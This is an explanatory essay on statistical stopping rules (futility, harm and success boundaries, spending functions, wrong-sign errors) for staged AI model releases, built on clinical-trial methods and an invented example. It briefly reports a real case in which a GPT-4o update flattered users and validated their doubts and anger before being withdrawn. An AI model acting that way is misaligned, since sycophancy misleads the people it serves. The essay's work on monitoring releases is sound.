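# Interim stopping rules for staged AI deployments: one-sided tests, futility boundaries, harm boundaries and errors in the wrong direction

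## Staged releases, repeated looks and how a stopping boundary is set

In a staged deployment, the operator of an AI system gives a new version to a small share of users, studies the results, and then decides whether to give it to more. Each decision rests on an interim look, an analysis of the results before the planned end of the release. An interim stopping rule fixes in advance which results at a look will lead the operator to expand the release, hold it where it is or withdraw it. Statisticians developed the mathematics of such rules mainly for clinical trials, where the same problem arises with new drugs.

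OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a staged release of an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The company first ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI began the full rollout on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By 27 April the company could see that the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version. GPT-5.6 was released more slowly, going first to about 20 vetted partners. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department cleared it for wide release in July, after weeks of government testing.

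Neither account gives enough numbers to calculate with, so this example uses an invented release. An operator wants to know whether a new assistant model solves more requests than the old one. It starts with a small share of its users and randomly splits their conversations evenly between the two models. It plans four looks, after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 conversations per model, and brings in a larger share of users after each look that goes well. At the first look, the old model has solved 1,200 of its 2,000 requests (60%) and the new one 1,264 (63.2%). The operator has to decide whether that difference is large enough to call the new model better.

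### The vocabulary of a single test

A statistical test assesses the evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is that the two models solve the same share of requests. Even if that were true, the two counts would differ by luck. The standard error, here about 1.54 percentage points, measures how much difference luck typically produces. The z-score is the observed difference divided by its standard error, so at the first look it is 3.2 / 1.54, or about 2.08. It is positive when the new model did better and negative when it did worse.

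The false-alarm rate (also called type I error, or alpha) is the probability of crossing a boundary when the null hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis is true and there is only one look, the z-score lands above 1.96 in 2.5% of cases and below −1.96 in another 2.5%. A one-sided test can reject the null hypothesis in only one direction. At the 2.5% level, a z-score of 1.96 or more counts as proof of benefit, and a low score never leads to rejection. A two-sided test with cut-offs at 1.96 and −1.96 can reject in either direction, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. Its upper half is the same as a one-sided test at 2.5%, which is why the same boundary is described with both figures.

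For a one-sided test, statisticians usually widen the null hypothesis from "no different" to "no better", as May and Gillen (2018) do in *Introduction to Clinical Trials* and Anderson, Zhao and colleagues (2023) do in *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years*. The null hypothesis then includes both a model that is exactly as good as the old one and a model that is far worse, and a one-sided test cannot distinguish between them.

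Power is the probability of crossing the boundary when there is a real difference of a stated size. Suppose the new model's true solve rate is 2.5 percentage points higher. After 8,000 conversations per model, the standard error is about 0.77 points, so the z-score will average about 3.24, which is 1.28 above the cut-off of 1.96. The z-score is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1, so it falls more than 1.28 below its average about one time in ten. The invented release therefore has about 90% power to detect a 2.5-point improvement, provided that the operator looks only once, at the end.

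### Why repeated looks need a rule

The operator looks at the data four times, so if it declares success the first time z reaches 1.96, it has four chances of a false alarm. *Lecture 4*, a set of University of Washington course slides on interim monitoring, gives the actual false-alarm rates for a two-sided test at the nominal 5% level: 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty. The rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit, so an operator who keeps refreshing a dashboard and stops as soon as the result is "significant" will eventually find a difference between two identical models. These rates are calculated, and they apply to drugs, websites and AI systems alike as long as the data behave like independent observations.

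Two looks give a false-alarm rate of 8.3% rather than 10% because the second look reuses the data from the first. If the first z-score is close to zero, the second is likely to be fairly close to zero too. The correlation between the two z-scores is the square root of the ratio of the smaller sample size to the larger, so a halfway look and a final look have a correlation of √0.5, about 0.71. The less the data overlap, the closer the looks are to being independent. The slides take the extreme case of one look after 10 observations and another after 10,000, where the results are almost independent and the false-alarm rate is about 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. In this worst case, five looks give 22.6% and ten give 40.1%. Staged deployments tend to be closer to the worst case because operators tend to grow a release by multiples. If the data grow tenfold from one look to the next, the correlation is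 only 0.32.

May and Gillen simulated 100,000 experiments with no real effect and tested each one after 25, 50, 75 and 100 observations. About 5% of the experiments were significant at each look, as intended, but 12.7% were significant at one or more looks. Well over half of those were significant at exactly one of the four. Many of these false alarms disappear at later looks, but someone who stops at the first significant result doesn't see that happen.

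According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*, the statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. He also insisted that trial protocols should fix the number and timing of looks beforehand.

### Who does the looking

In clinical trials, this job usually goes to people who do not run the trial. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines a data monitoring committee as a group with relevant expertise that regularly reviews the accumulating data and recommends to the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) whether to continue, modify or stop. The sponsor sets up the committee, but the committee should be independent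 of it. Often only the committee can see how the treatment groups compare while the trial is running. According to *Lecture 4*, a committee usually has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and meets once or twice a year. The sponsor makes the final decision and almost always follows the committee's advice.

Independence matters because interim results change how people behave. May and Gillen note that investigators may lose enthusiasm after seeing bad early numbers or publish too soon after seeing good ones. They also warn against decisions made "in the heat of the moment", when sponsors are applying pressure and nobody has thought through how much toxicity a given benefit is worth. They recommend a charter that sets out what the committee monitors and the sponsor's obligations to it, and an interim analysis plan that fixes the timing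 of the looks, the decision criteria and the reasons for them.

How much of this applies to AI is debatable. A committee that meets twice a year can't oversee a rollout that takes two days. The FDA has a similar doubt about committees in short drug trials, and suggests that sponsors who want one build in pauses, for instance before each dose increase. Such a pause is probably the closest thing in medicine to the decision before each stage of a deployment. But AI developers still need some prior agreement on how to weigh the results. In OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, while the A/B test looked good. The company decided how to weigh these results after it had seen both, and launched the update.

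### The information fraction

How strict a look should be depends on the share of the planned data collected so far, which statisticians call the information fraction. Neither the calendar nor the percentage of users measures this properly. For a comparison of averages or success rates with equal groups, the information fraction is the number of observations so far divided by the number planned. The invented release has information fractions of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When a trial measures the time until an event such as death, patients who have not yet had the event add little information, so the fraction counts events. If 58 of an expected 200 deaths have occurred, the fraction is 0.29.

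More exactly, information is one divided by the variance of the estimated difference. If the new model handles m conversations and the old one handles n, the information is proportional to 1 / (1/m + 1/n). It therefore depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which matters in a staged deployment because the groups are often very unequal. Suppose an operator handles a million conversations at each of three stages, and sends 1%, then 10%, then 50% of them to the new model. The stages contribute 9,900, 90,000 and 250,000 units of information. After the first stage, the operator has handled a third of the conversations but has less than 3% of the total information, and after the second it has 29%.

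A weakness of the information fraction is that the operator has to guess its denominator. When the operator is counting rare events, the denominator is the total number that will occur, and if that guess is wrong, the fraction is wrong at every look before the last.

### Three fixed boundaries

A success boundary is the z-score above which an interim look counts as proof of benefit. Each look has its own boundary, and the boundaries are set so that a new model that is no better has a 2.5% chance of ever crossing one. Infinitely many sets of boundaries meet this condition, and the classic proposals differ in how they divide the 2.5% among the looks.

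The oldest of these boundaries, Haybittle-Peto, originally required a z-score of 3 at each interim look and the usual 1.96 at the end. False alarms at the interim looks are rare, but they raise the total two-sided false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.25%, according to Anderson and colleagues. A modified version gives each interim look a one-sided false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the final look the remainder of a 2.5% total. With three interim looks, the remainder is 2.5% − 0.3% = 2.2%. The total stays within 2.5% regardless of when the looks happen or which test the operator uses, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

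Pocock's 1977 boundary is the same at every look. For four equally spaced looks, it is 2.361. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary starts very high and falls in proportion to one over the square root of the look number. With four looks, it starts at 4.048 and falls to 2.862, 2.337 and 2.024.

The table gives each boundary as a z-score. To make the boundaries easier to judge, it also gives, in brackets, the lead in solved requests that the new model would need in the invented release.

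| Look | Information fraction | Haybittle-Peto (modified) | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.090 (95) | 2.361 (73) | 4.048 (125) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.090 (134) | 2.361 (103) | 2.862 (125) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.090 (165) | 2.361 (126) | 2.337 (125) |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.014 (124) | 2.361 (145) | 2.024 (125) |

The lead at the first look was 64. An operator using a critical value of 1.96 at every look would have needed a lead of only 60 and would have declared success. Under all three boundaries, the release continues without a conclusion at this look.

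The last column shows that under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the new model passes if it is 125 requests ahead at any look. The Haybittle-Peto column shows a defect that *Lecture 4* calls "reversal of fortune". A lead of 160 at the third look is too small to pass, but if the new model then does worse than the old one over the last 2,000 conversations and its lead drops to 130, it passes. It is hard to see why that should convince anyone. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is the steepest descending boundary that avoids this defect, because a model that was short of 125 and then lost ground is still short of 125.

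Pocock's boundary makes early success easiest but requires a larger lead at the final look. A final lead of 130 fails under Pocock's boundary, although it is enough under the other two rules and would be enough with no interim looks, where the cut-off would be 121. To recover the lost power, the operator needs more data. In the slides' example, a drug trial with 90% power needs 165 patients per group without interim looks. With four looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary and 195 under a Pocock type. In the same proportion, the 8,000 conversations per model would become about 8,150 or about 9,420. According to the slides, Pocock recommends against using his own procedure.

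High early boundaries also make sense because early data can be unreliable. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) reports that one large heart trial chose O'Brien and Fleming's version because the first patients are not always like the later ones, early events are few, and randomisation may not yet have balanced the groups. The first users of a new assistant may also be unusual, but the operator can tell how unusual only from its own data.

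With any stopping boundary, an experiment that stops early on a good result tends to overstate the benefit. If the new model is truly 2.5 points better, it can cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the first look only if it appears to be at least 6.2 points better. If an operator stops there and publishes the 6.2, much of that difference is due to chance. Crossing the boundary is therefore decent evidence that the new model is better, but the observed difference is a poor estimate of the size of the improvement.

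### The spending function

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries are correct only if the looks are equally spaced and their number is known from the start, but in practice committees meet when their members can travel. This became a problem in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. According to DeMets and Lan, the trial's board had scheduled seven meetings and adopted O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At the sixth meeting the z-score for mortality was 2.82, against a boundary of 2.23, and the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics then noticed that the meetings had been scheduled by date, with unequal numbers of deaths between them. They also asked how the boundaries would have changed if the board had wanted to meet again a month later.

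Lan and DeMets answered in 1983 with the spending function. Instead of fixing the boundaries, the planner fixes a schedule that says how much of the allowed false-alarm rate may be used up by each information fraction. The schedule starts at zero and ends at the full 2.5%. When a look takes place, the analyst works out the information fraction, reads off how much has become available, and calculates the boundary that spends exactly that much. The most popular schedule imitates O'Brien and Fleming:

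α*(t) = 2{1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)}

Here t is the information fraction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The constant 2.2414 makes α*(1) equal 0.025.

*Lecture 4* works through a drug trial with 200 expected deaths and three unequally spaced looks.

The first look comes at the 58th death, so t = 0.29. Dividing 2.2414 by √0.29 gives 4.16, and the formula gives α*(0.29) = 0.0000315, so the analyst may spend about three chances in 100,000 of a false positive. No error has been spent yet, so the boundary is the z-score that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability, which is 4.00.

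The second look comes at the 110th death, so t = 0.55 and α*(0.55) = 0.0025, which is the total for both looks. The analyst therefore needs the number c for which the probability of crossing 4.00 at the first look or c at the second is 0.0025. Because the two z-scores are correlated, there is no simple formula for c, and a computer has to find its value, 2.81, by numerical integration or simulation.

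At the last look, t = 1 and the whole 0.025 is available. The same calculation over three looks gives a boundary of 1.97, barely above the 1.96 for a trial with no early looks. The increase is so small because nine tenths of the allowance was still unspent before the last look.

The University of Wisconsin offers free software for this, described in *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method*. Another schedule, the Pocock-like α*(t) = 0.025 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), releases more than a third of the allowance in the first quarter of the data. *Spending functions*, a chapter of the manual for the trial-design program gsDesign, shows that for four equally spaced looks this schedule gives boundaries between 2.350 and 2.368, close to Pocock's constant 2.361. Anderson and colleagues report that regulators often prefer O'Brien-Fleming-like boundaries for the large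 trials that support drug approval. They see a place for Pocock-like boundaries in early development, where a company wants a quick decision and knows little about the drug.

The same manual gives the example of an 881-patient trial planned with five looks, at boundaries of 3.25, 2.99, 2.69, 2.37 and 2.03. The first two looks happened on time, but the third came late, at 575 patients instead of 529, and the fourth never happened. The software recalculates the third boundary as 2.59, lower than planned because more information is available. The final boundary becomes 2.01 because the error allowance for the missing look has not been used. An operator whose rollout slips by a week, or who skips a stage, can recalculate the remaining boundaries in the same way.

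If the looks can come at any time, an operator whose result is nearing the boundary might schedule an extra one. That would break the theory's assumption that the timing does not depend on the results. DeMets and Lan cite work suggesting that breaking this assumption does little harm with the usual smooth schedules, even when a promising trend leads the committee to look more than twice as often. With a badly chosen schedule and a determined effort to cheat, the false-alarm rate can double. It is still wise to write down the timing of the looks in advance, because an outsider who reads the results later can't easily tell whether an extra look was added in the hope of crossing the boundary.

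DeMets and Lan also say that these boundaries are not absolute decision rules. In the propranolol trial, the boundary was one of several considerations, and the board talked at length even after the z-score had crossed it. The board knew that the drug worked over three years, but stopping meant never learning from that trial whether it worked over five.

### What a success boundary leaves out

In the earlier example, the operator sends 1%, 10% and 50% of its conversations to the new model. Under the O'Brien-Fleming-like schedule, the success boundary is about 13 at the first look, which has less than 3% of the information, and about 4 at the second. No plausible improvement will produce a z-score of 13 on so little information, so in practice the 1% stage cannot prove benefit. If the operator waited for proof before each expansion, it would never leave the first stage.

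Operators show a new model to 1% of users first so that they can find out whether something is wrong with it while few people are exposed. A success boundary doesn't help with this. In a drug trial that has only a success boundary, the rule is to continue whether the z-score is 1 or −5. A sensible committee would intervene at −5, but it would have no preset rule for doing so. The operator therefore needs a harm boundary with its own false-alarm rate, and perhaps a futility boundary for a model that is harmless but offers too little benefit to justify continuing. It may also want tests that stay valid whenever they are checked, since a serious fault can appear between scheduled looks.

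A stopping rule also has to use the right metric. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests of the GPT-4o update "didn't have the right signals" to show the update's sycophancy in enough detail. A very strict success boundary on user ratings might have delayed the update until more data came in, but users would presumably have kept liking it, and it would have passed.

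## What counts as an error in the wrong direction

An operator can go wrong by getting the sign of a difference wrong, which is an error in the wrong direction in the strict statistical sense, or by getting the sign right but misjudging which sign is good. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update was probably the second kind of mistake. Users did seem to like the update, so the A/B test gave the correct sign, but OpenAI wrongly treated "users like it more" as "better".

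The first problem is a wrong-direction error on a metric where higher is clearly better, such as the solve rate in the invented release. The operator makes this error by concluding that the new model is better when it is truly worse, or worse when it is truly better. The true difference is the one the operator would find with unlimited conversations. In a false alarm, the operator concludes that there is a difference when the true difference is zero. In a missed effect, there is a true difference but the data cross no boundary.

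| Truth | Operator concludes "better" | No conclusion | Operator concludes "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model is better | Correct | Missed effect | Wrong-direction error |
| No difference | False alarm | Correct | False alarm |
| New model is worse | Wrong-direction error | Missed effect | Correct |

The null hypothesis in the table is "no difference". If it were instead "no better", the wider null hypothesis of a one-sided test, calling a worse model better would be a false alarm as well as a wrong-direction error.

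### Tests with three conclusions

A textbook two-sided test either rejects "no difference" or doesn't. Read strictly, a rejection means only that the models differ. Some test statistics don't even show which model did better. Suppose the new model had solved 1,100 of its first 2,000 requests and the old one 1,200 of its first 2,000. The z-score is −3.2, but the chi-squared test, a common choice for comparing counts, uses z², which is 10.2. It would still be 10.2 if the two models swapped results.

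Rice and Krakauer's *Three-Decision Methods* (2023) recounts that the statistician Frederick Mosteller wrote in 1948 of rejecting a false null hypothesis "for the wrong reason", and that a significant result with the wrong sign became known as a type III error. The term never had one fixed meaning. In 1957 Allyn Kimball used it for giving the right answer to the wrong problem, which is a fair description of what happened with the GPT-4o update.

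In 1960, Henry Kaiser objected that a two-sided test can find a significant effect without establishing its direction, which he wrote "seems a sterile way to do business" (quoted in McDaid, Kutalik and Rousson, 2017, *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter*). He proposed running two one-sided tests, one in each direction, each with half of the false-alarm rate. At the 5% level, the operator concludes "better" if the test statistic is above 1.96, concludes "worse" if it is below −1.96, and draws no conclusion in between. Most people who run a two-sided test already read it this way, sometimes without saying so.

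"Nothing in between" has to mean that the direction is still unknown. It can't mean that the models are equal, and it isn't evidence of safety. Rice and Krakauer credit the idea of reserving judgement to Raghu Raj Bahadur in 1952. They explain that a test needs this option because a test that must always name a direction does little better than a coin toss when the true difference is small enough.

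Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, kept the three conclusions and dropped the null hypothesis. They argued that two treatments never have exactly the same effect. If that is so, only one of the two directional conclusions can be wrong in any experiment, and the test can allow a 5% error rate on each side instead of 2.5%. The cut-offs move from ±1.96 to ±1.645. McDaid and colleagues calculate that this raises the power from 70.5% to 80.4% when the true difference is 2.5 standard errors. With a single look, the invented release would need about 6,500 conversations per model for 90% power, instead of 8,000.

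Whether an AI operator should use the looser cut-offs depends on the metric. Two models with different weights will almost never solve exactly the same share of requests. But an update that changes only how a model handles images could leave a text-only metric unchanged, and then the looser cut-offs give a false-alarm rate of 10%. McDaid and colleagues offer a compromise with five possible conclusions. A z-score above 1.96 still means "better", and a score between 1.645 and 1.96 means only "at least as good". The same cut-offs below zero mean "worse" and "no better", and scores between −1.645 and 1.645 are inconclusive. This keeps the error rate at 5% even if the two models can be exactly equal on the metric.

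### How often a significant result has the wrong sign

Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison procedures*, renamed the mistake a type S error (S for sign) and changed how to count it. Their error rate is the share of claims made with confidence that have the wrong sign. For classical tests, it can be as high as 50%.

That is hard to square, at first, with a test that allows only 2.5% on each side. The two figures have different denominators. Let δ be the size of the true difference divided by the standard error. In a two-sided 5% test, the chance of a significant result with the wrong sign is Φ(−1.96 − δ), where Φ is again the normal probability from the spending function. This approaches 2.5% as δ shrinks towards zero and never exceeds it. But if δ is tiny, significant results with the right sign are almost as rare.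 Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, divide the wrong ones by all the significant ones:

type S error rate = Φ(−1.96 − δ) / [1 − Φ(1.96 − δ) + Φ(−1.96 − δ)]

The denominator is the power of the test, counting significant results of either sign.

| True difference, in standard errors | Significant, right sign | Significant, wrong sign | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
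|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 0.7% | 9% |
| 1 | 16.9% | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 0.004% | 0.007% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

If an operator ran 1,000 releases with true differences of half a standard error, it would draw the right conclusion in about 72, the opposite conclusion in about 7, and no conclusion in the other 921. With 80% power, about one in a million significant results has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin say wrong signs start to become a problem when power falls to about 10%.

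The 2.5% limit also applies only to a single look. Five unadjusted looks raise the false-alarm rate to 14.2%, so an operator would declare a very slightly harmful model better about 7% of the time. Stopping boundaries that keep the false-alarm rate at 2.5% on each side restore the limit.

### Why small early stages are the riskiest

The standard error shrinks as data come in, so the same model moves down the table during a release. Suppose the new model truly solves 0.77 percentage points fewer requests than the old one. At the planned first look, after 2,000 conversations per model, the difference is half a standard error, and about 9% of significant results would wrongly favour the new model. By the last look, after 8,000 conversations per model, the difference is a full standard error and the share is 0.9%. If the operator had looked after only 200 conversations per model, the share would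 have been about a third.

An error in the wrong direction makes a slightly harmful model look much better. With 200 conversations per model, a difference must be at least 9.5 points to reach significance, so a significant result with the wrong sign will show that model ahead by at least that much.

High early boundaries protect against this. If the operator uses O'Brien and Fleming's first boundary in both directions, ±4.05, the share of first-look crossings with the wrong sign falls from 9% to 1.4%, though almost no results cross a boundary that high. The greater danger is probably that somebody checks the dashboard informally, sees a plus sign and feels reassured. After 200 conversations per model, this harmful model would be ahead about 44% of the time.

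A small first stage can still show the direction of a large decline, though not of a slight one, because the risk of a wrong-direction result depends on the size of the true difference relative to the standard error. If the new model were 10 points worse, 200 conversations per model would give about an even chance of a significant result and practically no chance of one in the wrong direction.

δ depends on the true difference, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin insist that a plausible value must come from outside the experiment, since a significant estimate from a noisy experiment is always large. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents' children than among the others', a significant result with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference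 well under 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, 19% of significant results from such a survey would have the wrong sign, and if it were 0.1 points, 46% would. An AI company that has run many A/B tests can base its guess on the size of the differences its earlier releases made, which is a better source than most psychologists have.

In *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*, Gelman (2023) also rejects Jones and Tukey's reading of a significant result. He calls it a mistake to conclude that the direction of an effect is settled just because p is below 0.05, and gives the survey of parents as a counterexample.

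Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the type S error conceptually incoherent because its probabilities match either the ordinary false-alarm rate of a directional test or the false discovery rate (the expected share of positive findings that are false). *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which he co-wrote, recommends testing against the smallest effect that matters instead of against zero. In a reply below Lakens's post, Gelman still supports the regular use of type S calculations, but says he rarely needs them himself because he rarely selects results by statistical significance.

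Lakens seems to be right about how to set boundaries. A one-sided 2.5% test already gives a harmful model at most a 2.5% chance of being declared better, whatever the error is called. But a stopping rule acts only on results that cross a boundary, which is the kind of selection that Gelman worries about. An operator that has just seen an early crossing wants to know how far to trust the sign of the estimated effect, which the 2.5% limit doesn't measure.

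In Rice and Krakauer's scheme, a 5% test makes sense for someone who considers a wrong sign 40 times as bad as drawing no conclusion. With that weighting, a test with less than 12% power does worse than never drawing a conclusion. In the invented release, a two-sided 5% test at the first look has less than 12% power for any true difference under about 1.2 points. The scheme also treats both kinds of wrong sign as equally bad, which is doubtful for a deployment, because expanding a harmful model may hurt people, while withdrawing a good one causes some delay.

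### Harm recorded as "no benefit shown"

In the earlier example, the new model solved 1,100 requests against the old model's 1,200, for a z-score of −3.2. An operator running a one-sided test for benefit would record "no benefit shown", the same entry as for a z-score of +0.3. *One-Sided Test*, a documentation page from Statsig, which sells software for online experiments, acknowledges that such a test "never detects movement in the other direction".

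The operator has not concluded that the model helps, so this is not a wrong-direction error. Under the test's definitions it isn't an error at all, because a worse model satisfies the null hypothesis of "no better". An operator could run a hundred harmful releases this way and find its false-alarm rate and power exactly as planned. Rice and Krakauer point out that a one-sided test is a three-conclusion test with one conclusion removed. Whether an operator can ever safely remove one is disputed.

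### Metrics with no agreed good direction

So far we have assumed that a positive z-score means an improvement. For some metrics that AI operators watch, nobody can say in advance whether it does. A new model that refuses fewer requests may be answering more harmless questions or more dangerous ones. Longer sessions may mean that people are getting more done or that they are becoming dependent on the assistant.

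Suppose the old model refuses 120 of its first 2,000 requests and the new model refuses 80 of its first 2,000. The refusal rate has fallen from 6% to 4%, with a z-score of about 2.9 in absolute value. Whether this is a significant benefit or a significant harm depends on whether the operator has decided that fewer refusals are better or worse.

An operator that decides which direction counts as benefit after seeing the result can call any change an improvement. It can say that the model has become more helpful if the metric falls, or more careful if it rises. A comparison of two identical models would then have a 5% chance of producing "proof of benefit" in a test meant to allow 2.5%, and no result could count as harm.

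A larger sample makes sign errors caused by luck rarer, but it makes a misjudged direction more likely to do damage. If the true refusal rate falls from 6% to 4% and the fall is dangerous, an operator that counts it as a benefit has an 83% chance of declaring success after 2,000 conversations per model and almost a 100% chance after 8,000. The 2.5% limit doesn't prevent this, because it covers only errors caused by chance in the sampling.

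The operator has to decide which direction is good before it sees the data. For refusals, it can often do this by splitting the metric by type of request. Refusals of harmful requests should not fall, and refusals of harmless ones should not rise. Someone then has to sort the requests without knowing which model answered them. Harmful requests are usually a small minority, so the refusal metric for them will be much noisier than the overall one.

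Session length is harder to split, because the same three-hour conversation can be both useful and unhealthy. A shorter session may mean that the user got the answer sooner or gave up. Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't resolve this ambiguity, as the GPT-4o update showed. For a metric like this, a significant change in either direction should trigger a review, and the release should stay at its current size until the review is finished. Cut-offs of ±1.96 will send 5% of harmless releases to review at a single look, which is tolerable if a review takes a few days of reading conversations. An operator that wants to review only 2.5% of them can use ±2.24.

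The review needs its own rules, written before the release, for what the reviewers will look for in the conversations and what they would have to find to call the change harmful. Without these rules, the operator would again be choosing the direction after seeing the result.

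## When a one-sided test is enough and when it fails

Once an operator has decided which direction of a metric is good, it can choose to test only for movement in that direction. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether drug trials should use such one-sided tests. The case for them is serious and holds for some AI experiments, but it mostly fails once a model has real users.

### The case for testing in one direction

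Suppose a company will switch from its standard treatment to a new one only if a test shows that the new one is better. It will keep the standard treatment whether the new one has no effect or does harm. Serious harm is either unlikely or would be noticed without a formal test. The company therefore gains nothing by reserving half of its false-alarm rate for a finding of harm, and it can use the whole rate to test for benefit.

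Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016) make this case for rare diseases in *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* They point out that a trial team would reject a treatment that did significantly worse than the standard, and would also reject one that did exactly as well. Their example is a trial in osteosarcoma, a bone cancer with 150 to 200 new cases a year in the UK. In one version of the design, a two-sided 5% test needs 820 patients and a one-sided 5% test needs 646. The difference of 174 patients is about a year's worth of new UK cases, so the choice of test could decide whether the trial happens.

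A one-sided test reduces the required sample size by about the same percentage in any trial with 80% power. The sample size is proportional to (c + 0.84)², where c is the cut-off and 0.84 is how far the average z-score must lie above it to give 80% power. A cut-off of 1.96 gives 7.84 and a cut-off of 1.645 gives 6.18, which is 21% less. Lakens (2016), in *Don't like one-sided tests?*, puts the reduction at 20%.

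*The Alternative Hypothesis* (1989) concludes that confirmatory trials of a drug's efficacy should always use one-sided tests. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* cites reviews of more than 2,700 published hypotheses, over 90% of which predicted a direction, and argues that a two-sided test doesn't match a directional prediction.

But investigators can predict one direction and still care about the other. In a 1994 note in the BMJ, Martin Bland and Douglas Altman gave the usual condition for a one-sided test, which is that the investigators would respond to a large difference in the untested direction exactly as they would to no difference. *A randomized, controlled, prospective trial to evaluate the haemostatic effect of Lyostypt* applies this condition to two materials that stop bleeding after bypass surgery. Surgeons would keep using Surgicel, the standard material, whether Lyostypt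 turned out equal or worse. The trial had two stages, and its investigators thought it wasteful and ethically doubtful to continue after a bad first stage just to prove that Surgicel was superior.

Cox (1982), in *Statistical significance tests*, offers a check on whether the condition holds. Suppose that 60 of 100 preferences favour option D and 40 favour option C. If there were no real preference, the probability of 60 or more for D would be about 2.9%. But if the analyst would also have investigated a result of 40 for D and 60 for C, then extreme results in both directions count, and the probability is 5.7%. Almost any operator would investigate a new model that solved 100 fewer requests than the old one, so by Cox's check the operator's test is two-sided, even if its plan calls it one-sided.

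A one-sided test at 2.5% saves no data over a two-sided test at 5%, because both have the same cut-off for benefit. The figure of 174 patients in the osteosarcoma example comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false claim of benefit instead of 2.5%. That may be reasonable when patients are scarce, but an operator whose success boundary already uses 2.5% can add a test for harm without collecting any more conversations.

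### The same argument for an AI release

During a drug trial, patients outside it usually keep receiving the standard treatment until someone proves that the new one is better. In a staged deployment, the default is often to expand. The 1% stage is too small to prove benefit, so the operator expands unless something looks wrong. Only evidence of harm could then change the operator's decision, so a test for benefit alone would not affect it.

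"No effect" and "harm" also call for different actions. An operator can leave a useless update in place because users lose nothing by it, but must withdraw a harmful one and consider the people who have already used it. If a coding model has been adding bugs, withdrawing it leaves those bugs in users' software. The operator may have to warn those users, find out which change caused the problem and check whether its other products contain the same change. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o within days of finding that the update flattered people, but it would have had little reason to hurry if the update had made no difference.

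Being "worse than the old model" may be a weak sense of harm, but it still gives the operator a reason to undo a release. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman note in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* that when a trial compares two active treatments, the inferior one may simply do less good. The same is true of a staged release, which compares two working models. If the old model solved 60% of requests and the new one solves 55%, the new one may still be far better than no assistant. But its users would otherwise have had the old model, so the release has left them worse off.

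Bland and Altman's condition holds for many experiments before release. Suppose a team writes twenty versions of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and runs them on the same stored requests. The team will discard every version that is no better than the current prompt. No user sees the discarded versions, so it doesn't matter whether they were useless or harmful. A one-sided test that uses its whole false-alarm rate to test for benefit is therefore enough, as long as the team corrects for testing twenty versions. The test is no longer enough once the winning version reaches its first real users.

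The remaining argument for a one-sided test is that harm is implausible, or that somebody would catch it anyway. Two experiments, one on heart drugs and one on AI coding tools, show how wrong well-informed people can be about this.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the left ventricle, and these patients die at about four times the rate of other survivors. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats very well, so many doctors in the 1980s assumed that the drugs saved lives and prescribed them. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that earlier trials of such drugs had not shown that they saved lives.

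The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to find out. It planned to randomise 4,400 patients between a drug that had suppressed their extra beats and a matching placebo. The design had 90% power to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The designers reasoned that proving harm was not the trial's main purpose. They also expected a monitoring board to stop a trial that was going badly before there was conclusive evidence of harm.

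The board first met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, and recommended two changes. It cut the significance level for benefit from 5% to 2.5%, because it thought a claim of benefit should need the same evidence whether a trial is called one-sided or two-sided. This lowered the power from 90% to about 85%. The board also added a harm boundary, symmetric with the success boundary and with its own 2.5% level. It called the harm boundary advisory because it didn't want to be bound by a threshold when responding to a bad trend.

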